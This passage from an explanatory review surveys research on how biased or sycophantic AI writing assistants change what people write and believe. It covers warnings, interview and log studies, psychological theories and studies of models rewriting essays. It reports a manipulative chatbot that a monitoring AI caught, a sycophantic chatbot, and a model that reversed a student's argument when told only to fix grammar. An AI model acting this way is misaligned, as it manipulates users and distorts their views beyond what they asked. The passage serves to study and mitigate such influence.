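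A warning's wording probably has more effect when it gives people a reason to distrust the source. A partisan warning had more effect than a general notice, and a label that only identified a chatbot as AI had none. If the Cornell warning resembled a standard disclaimer, it may have been too bland. However, Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked about as well as the one that named the AI's side.

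Timing alone does not explain why some warnings worked and others failed. Orchinik and Rand gave their warning once, before the conversation, while the sycophancy banner stayed on the screen throughout. Attention is a more promising explanation. Writing an essay is demanding, and the older experiments suggest that a distraction soon after a warning can cancel its effect. Writers would also have to notice the bias as they work. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people given inline suggestions move from generating ideas to evaluating and elaborating on the AI's. An accurate, well-phrased suggestion can still be one-sided because of the arguments it omits, and a general warning does not supply those arguments.

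Whether the warned person had a position to defend fits the results better than any of these other differences. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot argued against almost everyone's existing view, DiGiuseppe and Robison's argued against a belief that every participant held, and the older research on forewarning also used messages that contradicted people's attitudes. The sycophantic chatbot, by contrast, took the user's side, and someone choosing a book usually has no position. The Cornell assistant favoured one side whatever the writer thought, so some participants already agreed with it and others may have had no firm view. A warning would give these participants little reason to argue back.

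This explanation is tentative because the experiments differ in many other ways, but the Cornell team could test it with data it already has. The team measured participants' views weeks before the writing task, so it could check whether the warning worked better for people who initially disagreed with the assistant's position.

### Warnings beside each suggestion

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may need "interventions in the moment, alongside the biased suggestions". With a note next to each suggestion, writers would not have to remember a warning from an earlier screen. The note could also include what the suggestion leaves out, such as the main argument on the other side. Researchers have not yet tested this idea with inline suggestions.

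Related experiments had mixed results. The sycophancy banner and the "Sponsored" labels achieved little, even though both were visible while the chatbot was influencing users, but neither was about what the chatbot had just written. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), a second AI that watched the conversation and privately alerted users to manipulation cut a manipulative chatbot's success rate from 65.4% to 30.4% among 120 participants. Advice specific to the conversation may therefore work where a fixed label does not.

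Training users is another possibility. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that playing the part of a language model in training made people less susceptible to AI persuasion. The exercise also raised their self-reported AI literacy, but that did not predict how much the AI persuaded them, so it is unclear why the exercise worked.

A test of warnings shown beside suggestions would need one group using a biased assistant and another using a balanced one. If the warnings made writers reject balanced suggestions as often as biased ones, writers would be learning to distrust the tool rather than to recognise its bias. Writers might also start to ignore frequent warnings, which a single session would be unlikely to reveal.

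## Interviews, writing logs and explanations of the shift

The experiments measured people's attitudes after they had written but did not show what happened while they wrote. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat and three colleagues interviewed 19 people who had just written with a biased assistant and analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Two of the four had co-authored the 2023 study.

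The interviewees, from the United States and Britain, did a version of the 2023 writing task. Immediately afterwards, they joined a video call in which the interviewer replayed the session, showing every suggestion as it had appeared, and paused to ask what they had been thinking. The replay gave them specific moments to recall, though people's accounts of their own thinking can still be wrong. The researchers also did not interview anyone who had written without AI suggestions.

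### Reading, agreeing and adapting

Based on the interviews, the researchers described three steps in what they call reactive writing. First, the suggestion takes the writer's attention. Suggestions appeared during pauses, when people are often working out what to say next. One participant, a trained writer, stopped to compose a thought and found a sentence on the screen. The participant said, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." The participant began typing fast to keep suggestions from appearing.

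The writer then decides whether they agree with the suggestion, and their standard can be low. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about its harms because they "weren't wrong". Another read the suggestions in full until about the fourth sentence, then began pressing Tab before finishing them.

Finally, the writer adapts the text to their own experience. One participant accepted general statements about social media connecting people around the world, then explained from personal experience why they were true. The same person was unsure that the benefits outweighed the harms and deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society", which softened the claim but kept the assistant's framing.

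A suggestion could influence what a participant wrote about even if the participant rejected it. Two participants whose assistants suggested views opposed to their own wanted to argue back, and one of them wrote about the suggested topic from the opposite side. A third rejected a suggestion but kept thinking about it and wanted to write a more personal version. One participant nevertheless denied any influence, reasoning that "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions".

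### Time and topics in the logs

Writers with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. The 95% intervals for the time saved run from about 1% to 14%, and even the top of that range is less than half of 31%. Time spent reading suggestions probably explains part of the gap. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds per session, compared with 72 seconds when the researchers simulated them during the control group's pauses, so assisted writers apparently spent around 40 extra seconds considering the AI's text.

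The researchers used language models to sort essays and suggestions into 20 topics, such as addiction, privacy, and connection with friends and family. When a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the essay covered it were 3.97 times as high as when the writer saw none. For text that people typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. As with the 2023 results, these odds ratios are larger than the ratios of shares. If a topic appeared in 10% of essays without a suggestion, it would appear in about 31% with one, or about 15% counting only self-written text.

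The main weakness of these figures is that an inline suggestion continues what the writer has begun. Someone who types that teenagers cannot put down their phones will probably get a suggestion about addiction, even though the writer introduced the topic. The researchers also added up suggestions and text over the whole session, so a sentence typed before a suggestion counted the same as one typed after it. Some topics may be common in both people's writing and language models' output, which would raise the ratios further. The researchers call their work "not strictly causal".

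Comparisons with the randomly assigned control group avoid this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group. Those with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections, friends and family. The time saving was also measured against the control group.

The researchers dropped sessions with incomplete logs or unusual timings, which removed 9% of the control group but 17% of the assisted writers, so the remaining groups may differ slightly. The comparisons also cover whole essays, including text that people accepted from the assistant, so the claim that suggestions changed what people typed themselves depends mostly on the interviews and the 1.65 figure. Comparing what the favourable and critical groups wrote themselves, topic by topic, would be a better test, and the 2023 data are public.

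### Four explanations of the attitude shift

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the 2026 experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism behind the shift in attitudes. She named cognitive dissonance, self-perception and biased scanning as possible explanations, all of which start from the idea that writing something can change what the writer thinks.

A simpler possibility is that the suggestions gave people new information. One interviewee said that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind without the assistant. If new information explains the shift, people who know little about a topic should move most, and reading the arguments should change attitudes as much as writing with them. The Cornell team included its fixed list of arguments to test this, and the list had a weaker effect. Jakesch and colleagues also argue that convincing arguments should change an essay gradually,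 whereas the 2023 posts leaned toward the assistant's side from the first sentence. This second point is weaker evidence, because a slanted first sentence may be text the writer accepted from the assistant and may show little about when the writer's attitude changed.

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions conflict. They can relieve it by changing the belief. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) asked what happens to a person's private opinion when they have to say the opposite. In early experiments of this kind, people who acted against their own view for a small reward changed their attitude more than people who received a large one, because the large reward gave them an excuse. For writing assistants, the theory predicts an attitude shift mainly among people who wrote against their own view and felt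 free not to.

A large replication casts doubt on the role of the freedom to refuse. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) included 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Some students wrote in favour of an unpopular university policy, usually higher tuition fees, while others wrote about an unrelated topic. Support for the policy rose by 1.00 point when the experimenter stressed that students could refuse, by 0.97 when the experimenter simply told them to write, and by 0.47 after the unrelated essay. Writing against one's own view shifted attitudes (*d* = 0.31), but the freedom to refuse made no detectable difference.

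Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalysed the data in *From the illusion of choice to actual control* and found that students who argued for the policy moved toward it only if they reported feeling free. But the students rated their freedom after writing the essay and giving their opinion, and those who felt free may have differed in other ways.

The students who argued against their own view reported more discomfort and conflict than the others, as dissonance theory predicts. But within that group, those who felt worse ended up less favourable to the policy, and Vaidis and colleagues found no sign that discomfort produced the change in attitude. Dissonance also fits the interviews poorly. The writers felt in control, but they mostly accepted suggestions they agreed with, so they had little conflict to resolve.

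Daryl Bem proposed self-perception theory in 1965 and presented it in 1967 as an alternative to dissonance theory. According to Bem's 1972 account, quoted in Psychology Fanatic's *Self-Perception Theory*, people work out their attitudes partly by observing their own behaviour, especially when "internal cues are weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable". Someone unsure about fracking might look back on their essay in favour of it and conclude that they support it. Unlike dissonance theory, this explanation doesn't require them to feel discomfort. It predicts the largest shifts among people without firm views, and little or no shift among people who see the text as the assistant's rather than their own.

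Biased scanning means searching one's memory for arguments on only one side, which makes those arguments come to mind more easily afterwards. The idea goes back to experiments by Janis and King in the 1950s. Festinger and Carlsmith report that people who improvised a speech against their own view moved further toward the speech's position than people who only heard it. If biased scanning explains the shift caused by a biased assistant, the shift should grow with the time a writer spends elaborating on one side, whether or not they accept any suggested text. It should be smaller, or reverse, in people who think of counterarguments instead.

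Biased scanning fits the interviews best. One participant described thinking less about the advantages of social media after seeing a suggestion about its disadvantages. Biased scanning could also explain why people who accepted no suggestions might still shift their attitudes, and why warnings that didn't supply the missing arguments made little difference. But this explanation rests on a few people's recollections, and several of these processes may operate at once.

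### An experiment to separate them

*Self perception theory* describes an experiment that compared dissonance and self-perception as explanations of attitude change. Participants took a placebo they believed would make them tense, relax them or do nothing. When they felt free to choose what they did, those who expected tension did not change their attitudes, apparently because they blamed their discomfort on the pill. If people simply inferred their views from their behaviour, their beliefs about the pill should not have affected their attitudes.

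A similar experiment with a biased assistant could test all four explanations. One group would write with the assistant as usual, and each of the other groups would write with it under one changed condition.

| Change | Explanation it tests | Result expected if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| People watch a replay of someone else's session instead of writing | New information | They shift as much as the writers |
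| Before writing, people hear that the lighting may make them tense | Cognitive dissonance | The shift shrinks because they blame the lighting for any discomfort |
| Before the survey, people see the answer they gave weeks earlier | Self-perception | The shift shrinks because they need not infer their view from the essay |
| Before the survey, people list arguments for the other side | Biased scanning | The shift shrinks because both sides come to mind |

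Seeing an old answer should have the opposite effect under dissonance theory, since it makes the conflict with the essay more obvious. People might also repeat the answer just to look consistent, so the researchers would need a control group that saw its old answers too.

The experiment would need about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a change halved a shift of *d* = 0.4. If the shift were 0.2, as in 2023, it would need about 1,570 per group. The five groups that see the suggestions would then together have three times as many participants as the two 2026 experiments combined.

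### Rewriting by models without a biased instruction

Two studies from 2026 examined a different kind of help, in which a model drafts or revises whole passages. The researchers did not tell the models to favour a side in either study.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini to use however they liked. Among the 27 who relied on it heavily, the share of essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher than in the control group. However, these people chose to rely on the model, and people with no strong opinion may be more likely both to rely on it and to write a neutral essay. Comparing everyone who had access to the model with the control group would avoid this problem.

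The same researchers had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021 before ChatGPT existed, and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The models changed the essays more than the students did, and in a common direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons". In its grammar edit, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the point. The overall comparison is less clear than this example, because the measure used for changes in meaning can also pick up changes in style.

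Röttger and colleagues had models write political paragraphs from a writer's rating of a proposal, from bullet points or from a full draft. Readers placed the writers' opinions 4.5 points further toward the extremes on a 100-point scale when AI had helped. Writers could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time.

The study on money and happiness found more neutral essays, while Röttger's study found more extreme political paragraphs. A likely reason is that Röttger's models always received the writer's position and could strengthen it, whereas people writing about money and happiness could ask for an essay without taking a side. The studies also used different measures, since a language model classified the essays about money and human readers rated the political paragraphs.

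Both studies examined the text and how readers perceived it. Neither tested whether the writers' own attitudes on the topic changed, so they do not show that ordinary AI editing persuades the people who use it. In a separate experiment with 7,996 people, Röttger and colleagues found that AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' attitudes 1.4 points further toward the view expressed than the same writers' unaided paragraphs did. A writer can therefore pass on to readers a stronger opinion than their own.

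Röttger and colleagues also tried to prevent the exaggeration. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly help. Generating several paragraphs and choosing the one closest to the writer's predicted position cut the effect from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers then preferred the AI's version to their own in 49% of cases, down from 59%, apparently in part because the chosen paragraphs sounded less confident and less clear. A company that selects for what users like would have little reason to adopt this method.

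### Changes to the interface

Inline suggestions interrupt people while they are thinking, so *Reactive Writers* proposes showing them only when the writer's direction is already clear. Suggestions that might change the topic or the position could appear less often and in a sidebar, where people would have to choose to look at them. Writers tend to treat a single polished sentence as the default, so the software could also offer several options and show how each would change the surrounding text.

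The researchers did not test these proposals. Offering several options would help little if a biased model wrote all of them, so at least one would need to argue for the other side. A sidebar would interrupt people less, but it could still show only one side.

In the 2023 data, suggestions were less often slanted when they finished a sentence the writer had started, which offers some support for waiting until the writer's direction is clear. An editor that only finished sentences would therefore show people slanted suggestions less often and let them begin each thought themselves, though most of its suggestions would still favour one side.
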